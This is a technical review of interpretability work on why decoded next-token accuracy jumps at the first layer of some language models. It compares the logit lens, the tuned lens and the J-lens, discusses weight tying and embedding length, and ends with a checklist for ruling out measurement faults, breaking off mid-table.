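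A reader objected that the curves for five and ten tokens fall in the same layers, so they don't show that early layers specialise in nearby text. One of the experimenters replied that both lengths count as short-range. Both views are consistent with early layers using nearby tokens, so the dispute hardly matters for the jump. A more important limitation is that the experiment compared hidden states without decoding them. "Sap" could change the hidden state at "iens" in a way that helps later layers recognise "sapiens" without changing the first layer's top five predictions.

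### How much of the jump context could explain

No published study appears to have disabled first-layer attention and measured the accuracy of predictions decoded right after that layer. A notebook that nostalgebraist released in 2021 lets readers examine the attention and MLP parts of each layer separately, but the post gives no accuracy figures from it.

The experiment would take little compute on GPT-2 Small. One option is to replace the earlier tokens with unrelated text of the same length. Deleting them would move the current token to the start, where Kamoda and colleagues found that GPT-2's position vector has exceptionally high variance. Another option is to let each head attend only to the current token. This would be better than setting the attention output to zero, which would also remove what the heads take from the current token, and at least one first-layer head attends mostly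 to that token. The altered hidden states would differ from those the tuned lens was trained on, so a fair test should include a lens retrained on them.

The evidence that context is the main cause of the jump is weak so far. A predictor that ignores the text could match the logit-lens score after GPT-2 Small's first layer, and a bigram table, which uses only the current token, could probably match the tuned-lens score of 9.0%. In Balogh's example, "Abraham" alone is enough to predict "Lincoln". Context could still supply some of the correct guesses, particularly after a common two-piece word or a familiar name, but the evidence seems to support crediting it with a minority of the gain at most.

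Models with rotary encoding combine word pieces sooner, so context could matter more to their early scores. If so, Llama-2 7B should improve most at the second layer, where its attention first moves information between the pieces. A rise entirely at the first layer would need another explanation.

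## Why does embedding geometry produce a jump in some models and not in others?

In a model with tied weights, the embedding output usually decodes to the token the model has just read, so the score for the correct token starts near zero. The score can jump at the first layer if what that layer adds is large compared with the embedding, as happens in GPT-2. In Gemma-2 2B, the input token often remains the top prediction for the first six layers, and the correct token overtakes it only around layer 17. Embedding length probably explains some of this difference, but the decoding method matters too.

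### Why tied weights decode to the input token

Tied weights give each token a single vector for both input and output. Without the final normalisation, the embedding output for token a gives a possible next token b the logit

S(a, b) = e_a · e_b

The input token's own logit is e_a · e_a, the square of its vector's length. Another token can have a higher logit only if its vector is longer, because e_a · e_b can't exceed the product of the two lengths. If the embeddings have similar lengths and point in clearly different directions, the input token ranks first. Arora described this result for GPT-2 in a forum comment and called the decoded embedding matrix a near-perfect autoencoder, a system that returns its own input.

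A lens that always returns the input token is correct only when the next token is the same. These immediate repeats may explain GPT-2 Small's 0.7% accuracy at the embedding output. The Wikipedia collection that Balogh used marks its headings with rows of equals signs, which would supply many repeats.

Tying also prevents the embedding output from representing word order. S(a, b) equals S(b, a), so raising "York" after "New" raises "New" after "York" by the same amount, although the second order is very rare in real text. The final normalisation doesn't solve this. Leaving out its centring step, the logit becomes

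logit(b after a) = e_b · (γ ⊙ e_a) / σ_a + e_b · β

where σ_a is the rescaling factor and γ and β are the learned weights and bias. The product with γ is the same in either order. The bias term depends only on b, so it can make "York" more likely everywhere but not specifically after "New".

If σ_a is about the same for every token, text generated from these probabilities would contain "York New" as often as "New York". The frequency of a followed by b is proportional to exp(c_a + c_b + S(a, b)), where c_b is the bias term and S(a, b) now stands for the first term. Swapping a and b doesn't change this expression.

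The layers have to break this symmetry and also overcome the input token's lead. If the first layer adds F at "New", then "York" outranks "New" when

F · (e_York − e_New) > e_New · (e_New − e_York)

again without the normalisation. The layer can achieve this by promoting "York", demoting "New", or both. Voita and colleagues' token detectors in OPT often do both. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints of deletion in some attention heads, which attend mainly to the current token and seem to write the negative of what they read.

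Tied weights don't always put the input token first. GPT-Neo 125M, an open model from EleutherAI, also has tied weights, but Arora found that decoding its embeddings always returns the token with the longest vector. *Mech Interp Puzzle 1*, a post on the same model, suggests a possible reason. The average cosine similarity between two tokens' embeddings is above 0.9, compared with about 0.3 in GPT-2 Small.

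An informal measurement posted online traced this to a large vector that all the embeddings share. The average embedding has a length of 11.4 and the shared vector has a length of 11, so by Pythagoras the part specific to each token has a length of only about 3. A token's match with itself therefore adds about 9 to its logit, on top of roughly 121 from the shared part. Another token can cancel that advantage if its vector extends just 0.8 further along the shared direction (0.8 × 11 is about 9), so the token with the longest vector gets the highest logit whatever the input was.

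### Models with separate matrices

Using separate embedding and unembedding matrices removes the symmetry. Elhage and colleagues note that we shouldn't expect the unembedding to be the inverse of the embedding. The embedding output could decode to a bigram guess instead of the input token, so the first layer would have less to add.

Small models tend to tie their weights, while large ones tend not to. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 as untied. Within the Qwen3 family, models with up to 4 billion parameters have tied weights and those with 8 billion or more do not. A comparison between a small and a large Qwen3 model therefore varies weight tying as well as size.

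Chang and Bergen's results don't support the idea that tying is the main cause of the low starting score, although they measured angles rather than scores. If it were, untied models should start closer to the output. But before the first layer, the median angle to the final hidden state is about 70° in both the tied GPT-2 Large and the bigram subnetwork of the untied Pythia 160M. Pythia's first layer also rotates the hidden state sharply, so the rotation doesn't require tying.

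Tying also changes what the embeddings represent. *By Tying Embeddings You Are Assuming the Distributional Hypothesis* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2024) found that words with similar meanings tend to have similar input embeddings, while words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar output embeddings. A shared matrix works better the more these two kinds of similarity coincide. Neither kind makes "York" similar to "New", so even the tokens ranked just below the top one at the embedding output should mostly resemble "New" rather than follow it.

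In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B to test whether the tied matrix is more like an input matrix or an output matrix. They fitted a linear map between the tied matrix and each untied matrix, then measured the cosine similarity between each token's two vectors. The average similarity was 0.719 with the untied output matrix and 0.525 with the untied input matrix.

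In the first 1,000 training steps of a tied model, about 70% of the signal reaching the shared matrix came from its output role. When the researchers multiplied the input role's signal by five, the matrix became slightly less similar to an output matrix (0.384 to 0.369) and more similar to an input matrix (0.216 to 0.222). The direction of these changes supports their explanation, but the changes are tiny and come from one training run per setting.

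To test whether this bias makes early layers harder to decode, they trained tuned lenses for three pairs of models and measured how far each layer's decoded distribution was from the final one. The table gives the approximate KL divergence at the input.

| Tied model | Divergence | Untied model | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 9.2 bits | OLMo-1B-0724 | 7.0 bits |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 17 bits | Pythia 2.8B | 7 bits |
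| Qwen3-4B | 25 bits | Qwen3-8B | 12 bits |

Lopardo and colleagues conclude that the first layer of a tied model contributes less effectively. But some of these numbers are suspiciously high. An even split over a vocabulary of V tokens has a divergence of at most log₂ V bits, or 15.6 bits for about 50,000 tokens. GPT-Neo's lens had a higher divergence than that, and an even split could reach 25 bits only if the vocabulary had about 33 million tokens.

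The likely reason is that the tuned lens hasn't finished training. Every lens in a comparison got the same number of training steps, and a tuned lens normally starts out identical to the logit lens. In a tied model, the logit lens often makes a very confident wrong guess, so the tuned lens needs more training to correct it.

The untied models also show no first-layer jump on this measure. In Pythia 2.8B and Qwen3-8B, the divergence rises slightly between the input and layer 1. Accuracy could still improve while divergence rises, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that every model's first layer makes a usable guess much easier to decode.

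### Why vector length matters

Most current models normalise the residual stream before each attention and MLP block reads it. With a_l and m_l for what the attention and MLP add, Csordás and colleagues write

a_l = Attention(Norm(h_l)), m_l = MLP(Norm(h_l + a_l))

Making an embedding longer doesn't change the attention's input, because Norm removes the length. It changes the MLP's input only by reducing the relative weight of a_l in the sum. The first layer therefore adds a similar update to short and long embeddings, but the update is much smaller relative to a long one.

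*Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) explains that the final normalisation multiplies the embedding, attention and MLP terms of each logit by the same factor. The decoded token ranking therefore depends on the relative sizes of these terms.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose the unembedding has only two tokens, "New" at (1, 0) and "York" at (0, 1). The first layer adds (0, 2) in both cases, and the final normalisation rescales the result to length √2 before decoding.

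| | Short embedding | Long embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding output | (1, 0) | (10, 0) |
| After the first layer | (1, 2) | (10, 2) |
| Rotation | 63° | 11° |
| Probability of "York" before | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Probability of "York" after | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Top-ranked token after | "York" | "New" |

The first layer adds the same update in both columns, but only the short embedding produces a jump. With the long embedding, it takes six such updates for "York" to overtake "New". A plot of top-1 accuracy would show a sudden shift at layer 6, even though every layer contributed equally.

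### Embedding length in real models

Gemma's code multiplies each embedding by the square root of its number of dimensions before the first layer. For Gemma-2 2B, with 2,304 dimensions, the multiplier is 48. The unembedding uses the same matrix without the multiplier, so Gemma resembles the case in the long-embedding column. The GPT-2 and Llama models have no such multiplier. We can't infer the ratio from the multiplier alone, because training could have made the embeddings shorter or the layers' updates larger to compensate.

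Measurements of the residual stream suggest that the embedding remains a large part of it in Gemma. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that, over the layers it analyses, the stream's length grows by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 Small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and only 1.5 in Gemma-2 2B. If everything the layers add is at right angles to the starting vector, the final vector is 48° from the starting vector when the growth factor is 1.5 and 77° when it is 4.3. The right-angle assumption is a simplification, and the analysed layers may not begin at the embedding output.

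Growth of the residual stream can also, by itself, make the first layer stand out. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) considers layer outputs that are independent and all of length 1. After L layers, the stream typically has length √L, so the next layer would have to add a vector of about that length to overwrite it. If the embedding also has length 1, the first layer turns the stream by 45°, the second by 35° and the tenth by 18°. If the embedding has length 10, the turns are all close to 6° and no layer stands out.

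On this account, a first-layer rotation could arise even if the first layer did the same kind of computation as the others. In real models, later layers partly compensate by writing longer vectors. This is consistent with Csordás and colleagues' finding that the vectors' relative sizes stay steady through the first half of Llama 3.1 70B.

Changing the stream's total length without changing its proportions doesn't affect decoding. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that divides the sum of its first n attention and MLP outputs by √n to stop the stream from growing. For a given set of outputs, this division doesn't change the stream's direction, so the model could still have a first-layer jump even if the stream's length stays flat across layers.

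The size of the layers' total contribution relative to the embedding depends on training as well as design. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) shows mathematically that, at the start of training, this contribution can be larger than the embedding, about equal to it or smaller, depending on the scale of the initial weights. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) found an unusual pattern across the layers of trained Gemma-3 models, but not in Gemma-3 4B with random weights. Gemma's odd behaviour may therefore have causes besides the multiplier.

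### The late shift in Gemma-2

In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) looked for the depth at which a model stops representing the current token and starts representing the next one. They applied direct decoding to Gemma-2 2B, first on a passage about the Fourier transform. At the embedding output and through the first six layers, "musical", "chord" and "the" all decode to themselves. The middle layers produce a mixture of input tokens and irrelevant ones such as "AnchorStyles". From layer 21, most positions decode to the next token or something related to it. "Musical" decodes to itself through layer 20 and then to "instrument", which is a sensible continuation, although the actual next word is "chord".

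For a broader test, they used 1,000 sequences from WikiText, the kind of text on which Balogh scored GPT-2 Small. At each layer, they counted how often the top five tokens included the input token and how often they included the next token in the text. The second count is top-5 accuracy, the score this report is about, which few studies have plotted for a newer model. The two curves cross around layer 17 of 26.

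This is good evidence against a large first-layer jump in Gemma-2 2B under direct decoding, but a rise of two or three percentage points, like GPT-2 Small's, would be easy to miss beside the late shift. The two counts can also overlap, because "New" and "York" can both be in the top five.

To avoid relying on a top-5 cutoff, Lys and colleagues also measured cosine similarity between each hidden state and the embeddings of the input and next tokens. A further measure places the hidden state on a line between the two embeddings:

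t = (h_l − e_in) · (e_out − e_in) / ‖e_out − e_in‖²

Here t is 0 at the input token's embedding and 1 at the next token's. Repeating these measurements on Llama-3.2 3B and Mistral 7B gave the same kind of shift at different depths.

These results may also explain why Gemma-2 9B's early layers gave a wrong token a probability close to 1 in Da Silva and colleagues' study. The wrong token may be the input token, since tied weights and a scaled-up embedding would produce this combination of high confidence and low accuracy. However, Da Silva and colleagues didn't identify the token, and Lys and colleagues tested only the 2B model.

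### Weakening the embedding's contribution

Lys and colleagues suspected that the leftover input token interferes with prediction, so they trained models that weaken it. The models had 12 layers and 150 million parameters, followed the GPT-2 design, and learned from 10 billion tokens of educational web text. At one chosen layer, the researchers multiplied the incoming stream by a factor α:

h_(l+1) = α h_l + F_l(Norm(h_l))

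Setting α to zero removes the old stream entirely, which made training worse, so the experiments used only positive values. They tested each of the 12 layers in turn. Weakening the old stream at the first layer consistently improved validation loss.

This is very close to the two-dimensional example. At the first layer, h_l is the embedding output, and the normalisation discards its length before the layer processes it. Multiplying the embedding by α therefore has almost the same effect as making it shorter. A model with tied weights can't easily learn shorter embeddings, because shortening a token's embedding also lowers the logits the token can receive at the output.

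In another experiment, a model learned where to weaken the stream. It started with equal weight on all 12 layers and gradually shifted that weight toward the end of the network rather than the first layer. It scored 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points above the baseline on all four text collections. The gains are small, and the shift toward a late layer suggests that the embedding isn't the only thing worth weakening.

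Lys and colleagues report that weakening the stream reduces the mismatch between input and output representations. They don't report whether the model with the weakened first layer has a larger first-layer jump, which would have tested the length explanation directly.

### Reconciling the early and late shifts

Chang and Bergen place the main turn towards the output at the first layer, while Lys and colleagues place it deep in the network. The two groups studied different models. Chang and Bergen fitted linear maps to the hidden states of GPT-2 and Pythia, whereas Lys and colleagues compared hidden states directly with token embeddings.

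The table adds other results from both kinds of method.

| Models | Direct decoding | Fitted map |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Abrupt change at the first layer, small gain in accuracy | Sharp rotation and a clearer gain in accuracy at the first layer |
| Pythia | Correct answers improbable until a late spike | Sharp rotation at the first layer |
| Qwen2.5 and OLMo2, 32B | Almost no matches until late | Many matches from layer 1, no earlier value |
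| Gemma-2 2B | Shift around layer 17 | Not tested |
| Llama-3.2 3B and Mistral 7B | Late shift in similarity | Not tested |

The decoding method alone can produce the conflict. In Qwen2.5 and OLMo2, direct decoding and a fitted map give different results for the same hidden states. A fitted map can recover information in any direction, while direct decoding recovers it only along the unembedding directions. Chang and Bergen's angles are consistent with both results, since the hidden state after the first layer of GPT-2 Large is still 46.3° from the output, leaving a large rotation for later layers.

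But the decoding method can't fully explain why results differ. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist found an abrupt first-layer change in GPT-2, while Lys and colleagues found none in Gemma-2. Both used direct decoding, so the models must differ as well. Embedding length is a plausible explanation for Gemma, but not a general one, because Llama-3.2 and Mistral also shift late without a multiplier.

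Researchers could test these explanations in Gemma-2 2B with a simple experiment: subtract the embedding from the hidden state after layer 1 and decode only the remainder, which is what the first layer added. If the correct token often ranks high in the remainder, the long embedding is obscuring a jump. If it doesn't, the first layer hasn't added a prediction in a form that the unembedding can decode. Fitting Chang and Bergen's maps to the same model would show whether its first layer rotates the hidden state.

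### Three phases in Qwen2.5 and OLMo2

Lombardo and colleagues argue that predictive information is present early but in the wrong directions for the unembedding. They write the matrix in their trained lens as I + A_l, where I leaves the hidden state unchanged and A_l is the learned correction. They use a singular value decomposition to rank directions in the hidden state by how strongly A_l acts on them, keep the top few percent, and measure how similar these directions are from one layer to the next.

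In all eight models, the similarity rises, levels off and falls again, which they use to divide the layers into three phases:

| | First phase | Middle phase | Last phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their name for it | Seeding Multiplexing | Hoisting Overriding | Focal Convergence |
| Average share of layers | 20% | 59% | 21% |
| Top-1 matches, logit lens | About 1% | 3–10% | 30–50% |
| Their interpretation | Layers add several candidates | One candidate pulls ahead | Layers write it in the unembedding's directions |

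The paper reports the trained lens's top-1 score at layer 1 as about 20% in the introduction but 28–33% in the results section. The results section also reports a top-5 score about twice the top-1 score, so the final token would be among the top five at more than half of positions.

Added depth mostly lengthens the middle phase, while the first and last phases grow slowly. The updates are nearly at right angles to the existing stream throughout, and in the last phase they become up to ten times as large. This growth fits a late shift under direct decoding, since large updates along the unembedding directions can outweigh what is already in the stream. It also fits the untied OLMo2 models, where a leftover input token is less clearly an obstacle.

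The directions that the lens corrects most strongly don't necessarily contain the prediction, because the lens might need its largest correction to remove something, such as the current token's identity. Lombardo and colleagues also acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. The phases describe how the lens changes with depth, but their names imply somewhat more than that.

### Do the layers share coordinates?

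The unembedding can read an early guess only if the first layer writes it in the same coordinates as the last. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer adds stays in the residual stream unless a later layer removes it, which is a reason to expect some overlap. A first layer that wrote directly along the "York" direction would therefore help the final prediction even if later layers did nothing more with the guess. But the first layer doesn't have to use that direction, because later layers can also read the guess from other directions and rewrite it.

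A jump under direct decoding is evidence that the first layer adds or removes something along the unembedding directions. In a tied model, removal may account for much of the jump. A jump under a fitted map is weaker evidence that the first layer's output and the unembedding share coordinates, because the map can translate between different ones. If direct decoding shows no jump, the first layer may not have produced a guess about the next token, or the guess may be in other coordinates or too small relative to the embedding to show up.

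An informal experiment posted online in 2024 seems at first to show that layers don't share coordinates. The experimenters trained a linear classifier to identify which layer a hidden state came from. It was right 92% of the time for GPT-2 Small, which has 13 states (random guessing would be right about 8% of the time), and about 60% of the time for GPT-2 XL, which has 49.

Vector length explains only part of the classifier's accuracy. In GPT-2 Medium, accuracy fell from 83% to 64% when the experimenters gave every vector the same length. It fell to 66% when they trained the classifier on film reviews and tested it on news, so it had also picked up features of the text. Removing the four most useful dimensions barely changed accuracy, which suggests that the differences between layers are spread across many dimensions.

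The experimenters concluded that each layer uses its own subspace, but a much smaller difference between layers could produce the same result. If each layer only added its own constant vector to every hidden state, a classifier could perfectly identify which layer a hidden state came from, but the difference between "York" and "Jersey" would still point in the same direction at every depth.

*LayerRoPE* (2026) provides separate evidence that layers weight the coordinates differently. It found that in Llama-2 7B, the learned weights in each layer's normalisation change systematically with depth, in both size and direction. Early layers therefore apply different weights to the stream from the final normalisation weights that the logit lens uses.

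## How can one tell a jump in the model from a fault in the measurement?

A real jump should still appear when researchers score it correctly and use a different lens, and it should shrink when they disable the part of the first layer thought to cause it. Scoring mistakes are the easiest alternative explanation to rule out. In GPT-2, several common mistakes would make the curve fall at the first layer instead of rising. The choice of lens is a more serious concern, because the logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens can give very different early scores for the same hidden states.

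### Scoring mistakes

If the labels were shifted by one position, the input token would count as the correct one. GPT-2's embedding output decodes to the input token, so the measured accuracy would start near 100% and fall sharply across the first layer. In Gemma-2 2B, it would stay high for about six layers. By the last layer, the model would be marked correct only where it predicted an immediate repeat of the input token, so the measured accuracy would be far below the true accuracy.

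The mistake is easy to make because software doesn't treat the shift consistently. Hugging Face's GPT-2 code shifts the labels when it computes the loss, so users can pass in the input tokens unchanged as labels. But it returns the logits without a shift, so anyone computing accuracy has to compare the logits at each position with the next token.

Padding has a similar effect. Programs often extend short texts with copies of one filler token so that every text in a batch has the same length. If the scoring includes these positions, each filler token followed by another counts as an immediate repeat. If a fifth of the positions are padding, accuracy at GPT-2's embedding output could start near 20%.

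The first position of each text is unusual because it has no earlier tokens, but it can't change accuracy much. In texts of 128 tokens, it makes up 0.8% of positions, so including it changes accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points. That still matters at the embedding output, where GPT-2 Small's logit-lens accuracy is only 0.7%. The first position can have a far larger effect on averages of quantities with no upper limit, such as KL divergence or vector length.

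Leaving out the final normalisation can change the ranking at every layer, because GPT-2's normalisation includes learned weights and a bias. It also makes confidence depend on the length of the hidden state. If there are only two tokens and their logits differ by 1, the likelier one has a probability of 0.73. If a later hidden state points the same way but is 4.3 times as long, the difference becomes 4.3 and the probability rises to 0.99. Top-1 probability would then rise with depth even if the ranking never changed.

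| Mistake | Effect on a GPT-2 accuracy curve | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Labels shifted by one | Starts near 100%, collapses at the first layer | Compare the last point with the model's real accuracy |
| Padding or many repeated tokens | Starts too high | Leave out padding and immediate repeats |
| Hidden states off by one layer | Jump appears at the second layer, or the curve starts after it | Count the hidden states: one more than the number of layers |
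| Final normalisation left out | Wrong rankings throughout | Compare the last point with the model's real accuracy |
| Final normalisation applied twice to the last state | Only the last point is wrong | The same comparison |
| First position included | Small change, mostly visible at low scores | Score again without it |
| Top-1 probability plotted as accuracy | Starts near 100%, falls at the first layer | Check whether the calculation uses the correct tokens at all |

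The last layer is useful for catching mistakes because the logit lens should reproduce the model's output there. The J-lens should too, if its derivatives are for the last layer and it uses the same unembedding matrix, as in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026).

### Bias in the logit lens

A correctly scored curve can still mislead if the lens misrepresents the hidden states. Belrose and colleagues developed the tuned lens because the logit lens failed on several models. The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, but on GPT-Neo 2.7B it gave no plausible guesses for a sample passage before layer 21, and an extended version that kept the model's last layer helped only partly. On OPT-125M and BLOOM 560M, its top-ranked token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. In those two models, a next-token score would tend to stay low through half the network even if the first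 layer had computed a good guess.

They also measured a subtler fault by comparing each vocabulary token's average probability under the lens with its average probability in the model's final output. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the KL divergence between the two sets of averages was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, so the lens gave a typical token only 1/16 to 1/32 of the probability that the final output did. For comparison, the divergence between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B is only 0.0068 bits.

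Belrose and colleagues argue that the logit lens's bias prevents us from interpreting its curve as a model updating its beliefs, because a rational agent's beliefs shouldn't move in a direction that an observer can predict. This bias could produce a first-layer jump only if it changes at that layer, for example if the lens underestimates the probability of "the" much more before the layer than after it.

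### How a trained lens can hide or create a jump

The tuned lens is meant to remove this bias. For each layer, training looks for the matrix A_l and the constant vector b_l that minimise the average over positions of

KL( p_L ‖ softmax(W_U · Norm(A_l h_l + b_l)) )

where p_L is the model's final distribution. The constant stands in for the average output of the skipped layers, which the logit lens treats as zero. The matrix corrects for changes in how the layers represent information. Training runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

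Belrose and colleagues train the lens on the model's final distribution, p_L, instead of the correct tokens, so that training doesn't push the lens to learn more than the model has learned. But the lens can still learn to do what an early layer does. Apart from the position vector, the embedding output depends only on the current token, so the lens does best by returning, for each token, the average of p_L over all the positions where that token occurs. If the model is well calibrated, this average is the bigram distribution. Training therefore pushes the lens towards a bigram table before any layer has acted.

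In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, "New" is at (1, 0) and "York" is at (0, 1). A simple lens that maps (x, y) to (0, x) turns "New" into "York", and turns "York" into (0, 0), which favours neither token. The symmetry of tied weights prevents the logit lens from doing this.

A perfect lens would hide the bigram part of a jump, because the score at the embedding output would already be as high as the current token allows. Any later rise would have to come from context. A real tuned lens for GPT-2 Small has about 590,000 adjustable numbers per layer, far too few to hold a full bigram table. A jump under the tuned lens can therefore come from context or from nonlinear processing of the current token that an affine map can't imitate.

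A trained lens can also create an apparent jump, because each layer has its own lens and some may need more training than others. If the lens at the embedding output is still improving when training stops, its score will be too low, and the rise to the next layer will look larger than it is. Undertrained lenses probably affected the results for some of Lopardo and colleagues' tied models.

One test is to apply one layer's lens to another layer's hidden states. Belrose and colleagues did this with Pythia 12B and found that the loss usually rose only modestly between nearby layers. If the lens for layer 1 does about as well on the embedding output as the embedding output's own lens does, any remaining gap between the two layers probably comes from the hidden states rather than the lenses. A poor result would be less informative, because the embedding output differs sharply from later hidden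 states in Chang and Bergen's models.

The tuned lens's matrix may also contribute almost nothing. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compared all three lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the 2026 paper that introduced the J-lens. In the first third of the model, the tuned lens and the logit lens gave almost the same output once the constant b_l was removed. The tuned lens predicted better at those depths almost entirely because it added this same vector to every hidden state, whatever the text.

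This can't fully explain the result in GPT-2 Small, whose tuned-lens accuracy after one layer is higher than any constant guess can reach. It is still a good reason to report tuned-lens scores with and without the constant. The result for Sonnet 4.5 doesn't prove that its early layers contain nothing a trained matrix could use, because too little training could produce the same pattern if the matrix started as the identity.

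### Does the tuned lens use what the model uses?

Belrose and colleagues tested whether the lens and the model depend on the same directions in the hidden state. They identified the directions that most affected the lens's output, removed them from the model's hidden states by replacing each with its average value, and measured the change in the model's final output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between the directions' effects on the lens and on the model was 0.89. They found no direction that had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model.

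The second test checked whether an intervention changed the lens's probabilities and the model's final probabilities in similar ways. The intervention replaced the values of the ten most influential directions at a layer of Pythia 160M with values from a different text. The tuned lens matched the model somewhat better than the logit lens at every layer, but both matched it less well in earlier layers.

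These tests support the tuned lens as a general tool. They give less support for using it at the first layer, because the match is weaker in early layers and the 0.89 was measured three-quarters of the way through a 24-layer model.

### The J-lens in early layers

The J-lens needs no trained predictor because its matrix J_l is an average derivative computed from the model itself. By default, Gurnee and colleagues average over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. For Sonnet 4.5, they take the derivative of the second-to-last layer's output because including the last layer sometimes made the decoded tokens noisier.

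An average derivative can hide effects that vary by context. Suppose a feature of the hidden state raises the logit of "bank" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. The J-lens misses this feature because its average effect is zero, even though it affects every prediction. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) proposes a version of the lens that sorts each layer's hidden states into eight clusters and averages the derivative within each one.

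In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens shows no early jump. Gurnee and colleagues measured how often the lens's top-ranked tokens included the model's own first choice. The rate was near zero through most of the early layers, rose slightly about a third of the way through the model, and climbed steeply in the last few layers. They sampled 25 evenly spaced depths, so the curve may not show the first layer's effect separately, but a large and lasting jump would still have been visible.

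This is weak evidence that the model has no early guess, because the J-lens predicts the next token poorly. Through most of Sonnet 4.5's layers, its predictions were further from the model's final output than even the logit lens's. Gurnee and colleagues don't consider this a defect, since they designed the lens to find concepts that the model might express later. They say the early layers may contain nothing the lens could find, or the lens may fail to decode what is there.

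One of their experiments suggests that something does change a third of the way through the model. They replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and gradually varied the proportions. In the early layers, the hidden state moved smoothly from one country to the other. From about 38% of the model's depth, it switched abruptly. This measurement doesn't depend on the J-lens, but it concerns how the model interprets the current token, so it doesn't rule out the model predicting the next token in earlier layers.

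*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) found that the J-lens can decode some early hidden states in Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer Google model. From layer 1 onwards, it ranked a country's name first or second in the vocabulary at that name's position. The name is the input token, so a next-token score would count it as wrong. The J-lens did worse on ordinary words and often returned formatting tokens instead. Words with more dictionary senses tended to rank lower, as we would expect if averaging over contexts cancels part of their effect.

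The same study shows that a token can be easy to decode without affecting the answer. For questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas, both lenses decoded "Texas" at the last position before the answer. But when Zahedi and colleagues replaced Texas with another state at that position, the model gave the new state's capital in at most 8% of cases, compared with 92% when they made the same replacement at the word "Dallas". A first-layer guess could likewise be present in the hidden state and raise a lens score without contributing to the final prediction.

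### The J-lens on GPT-2

The informal 2026 test that measured the effect of GPT-2 Small's bias also compared the J-lens with the logit lens. On 60 prompts, the J-lens gave GPT-2 Small's final prediction a worse median rank than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. In GPT-2 Medium, the logit lens gave the better rank at 22 of 23 layers, and the two were nearly tied at the other (220 against 221). After GPT-2 Small's first layer, the median rank was 43 under the logit lens and in the thousands under the J-lens, so a first-layer jump could be visible under one lens and missing under the other.

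This result partly agrees with the original paper, which also found the J-lens worse at predicting the next token, though the tester presented it as a failure of the J-lens. It is more surprising that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all five future positions tested, because it should predict later tokens relatively well. In GPT-2 Medium, the gap grew from 5.0 nats at the nearest position to 7.3 at the farthest.

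The result calls for caution, partly because the tester was a self-described beginner who used AI to write the code. The tester fitted the J-lens on 30 sequences at first and later on 150. The small sample may not matter much, since Gurnee and colleagues needed only about ten prompts for the J-lens to beat the other lenses at finding concepts in Sonnet 4.5. But the result depended heavily on the first positions in each text. Leaving out the first 32 lowered the J-lens's average median rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408. The logit lens still did better at every layer, though the size of its lead evidently depends on the fitting procedure.

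The code passed two checks. Replacing J_l with the identity matrix reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the derivatives agreed with numerical estimates. *Silent Dissent* (2026) checked its own version of the J-lens more directly by comparing it with the original code on the same model. The two agreed to within 0.00000001.

Later work doesn't settle the disagreement, because it tests different models and measures different things. In Gemma-3-4B-it, the J-lens could identify which state a US city is in from the city's name by a median of layer 7, compared with layer 22 for the logit lens. That supports using the J-lens to find related concepts, but it doesn't measure next-token accuracy. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists noisy early-layer results among the method's limitations. Nobody appears to have published the J-lens's next-token accuracy before or after the first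 layer. Measuring it in GPT-2 would now be fairly easy, because the *MicroLens* software can load a ready-made J-lens for that model.

### Seven checks, in order

The cheapest checks come first, because a mistake in the labels would invalidate all the later ones.

1. **Verify the labels.** Compare the last layer's accuracy with that of the model's real output, and print a few positions with their input token, correct token and top guess. Leave out padding and the first position.
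2. **Score the input token.** Record how often it ranks first before and after the first layer. Then exclude it from the ranking at both depths and measure accuracy again. A large fall in the jump means that much of it came from demoting the input token. This test also excludes genuine repeats, so their share of the text should be reported.
3. **Subtract a frequency baseline.** If q(v) is the share of positions at which the lens guesses token v, and r(v) is v's share of the correct tokens, then shuffling the guesses between positions would give an expected accuracy of Σ_v q(v) · r(v). A lens that always guesses the same token scores exactly this much, so subtracting the baseline leaves it with zero.
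4. **Compare with bigram predictions.** Count how many of the newly correct tokens are also a bigram table's top guess.
5. **Truncate the context.** Replace the earlier tokens with unrelated text of the same length and score the same positions again.
6. **Change the lens.** Use at least the logit lens and a fully trained tuned lens, and score the tuned lens with and without its constant. The J-lens is a useful addition, but a low score from it isn't strong evidence against a jump.
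7. **Ablate the first MLP and the first attention block separately.** Replace the output of one, then the other, with its average over many texts, and decode immediately after the first layer.

For the last check, replacing the attention output with its average is better than setting it to zero. Belrose and colleagues point out that a lens may rely on some part of the hidden state always being large, even if that part contains no information about the text. Setting it to zero could ruin the score for that reason alone. Ablating attention also changes the input to the MLP, so it is worth running the test twice, once letting the MLP respond to the change and once holding its output fixed.

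The decoding should happen immediately after the first layer because later layers depend heavily on the first, as Lad and colleagues showed through deletions. Belrose and colleagues found the same dependence in Pythia 6.9B.

The table gives the result that each explanation predicts if it accounts for most of the jump.

| Check | Bigram prediction | Common tokens | Early context | Embedding geometry | Measurement fault |
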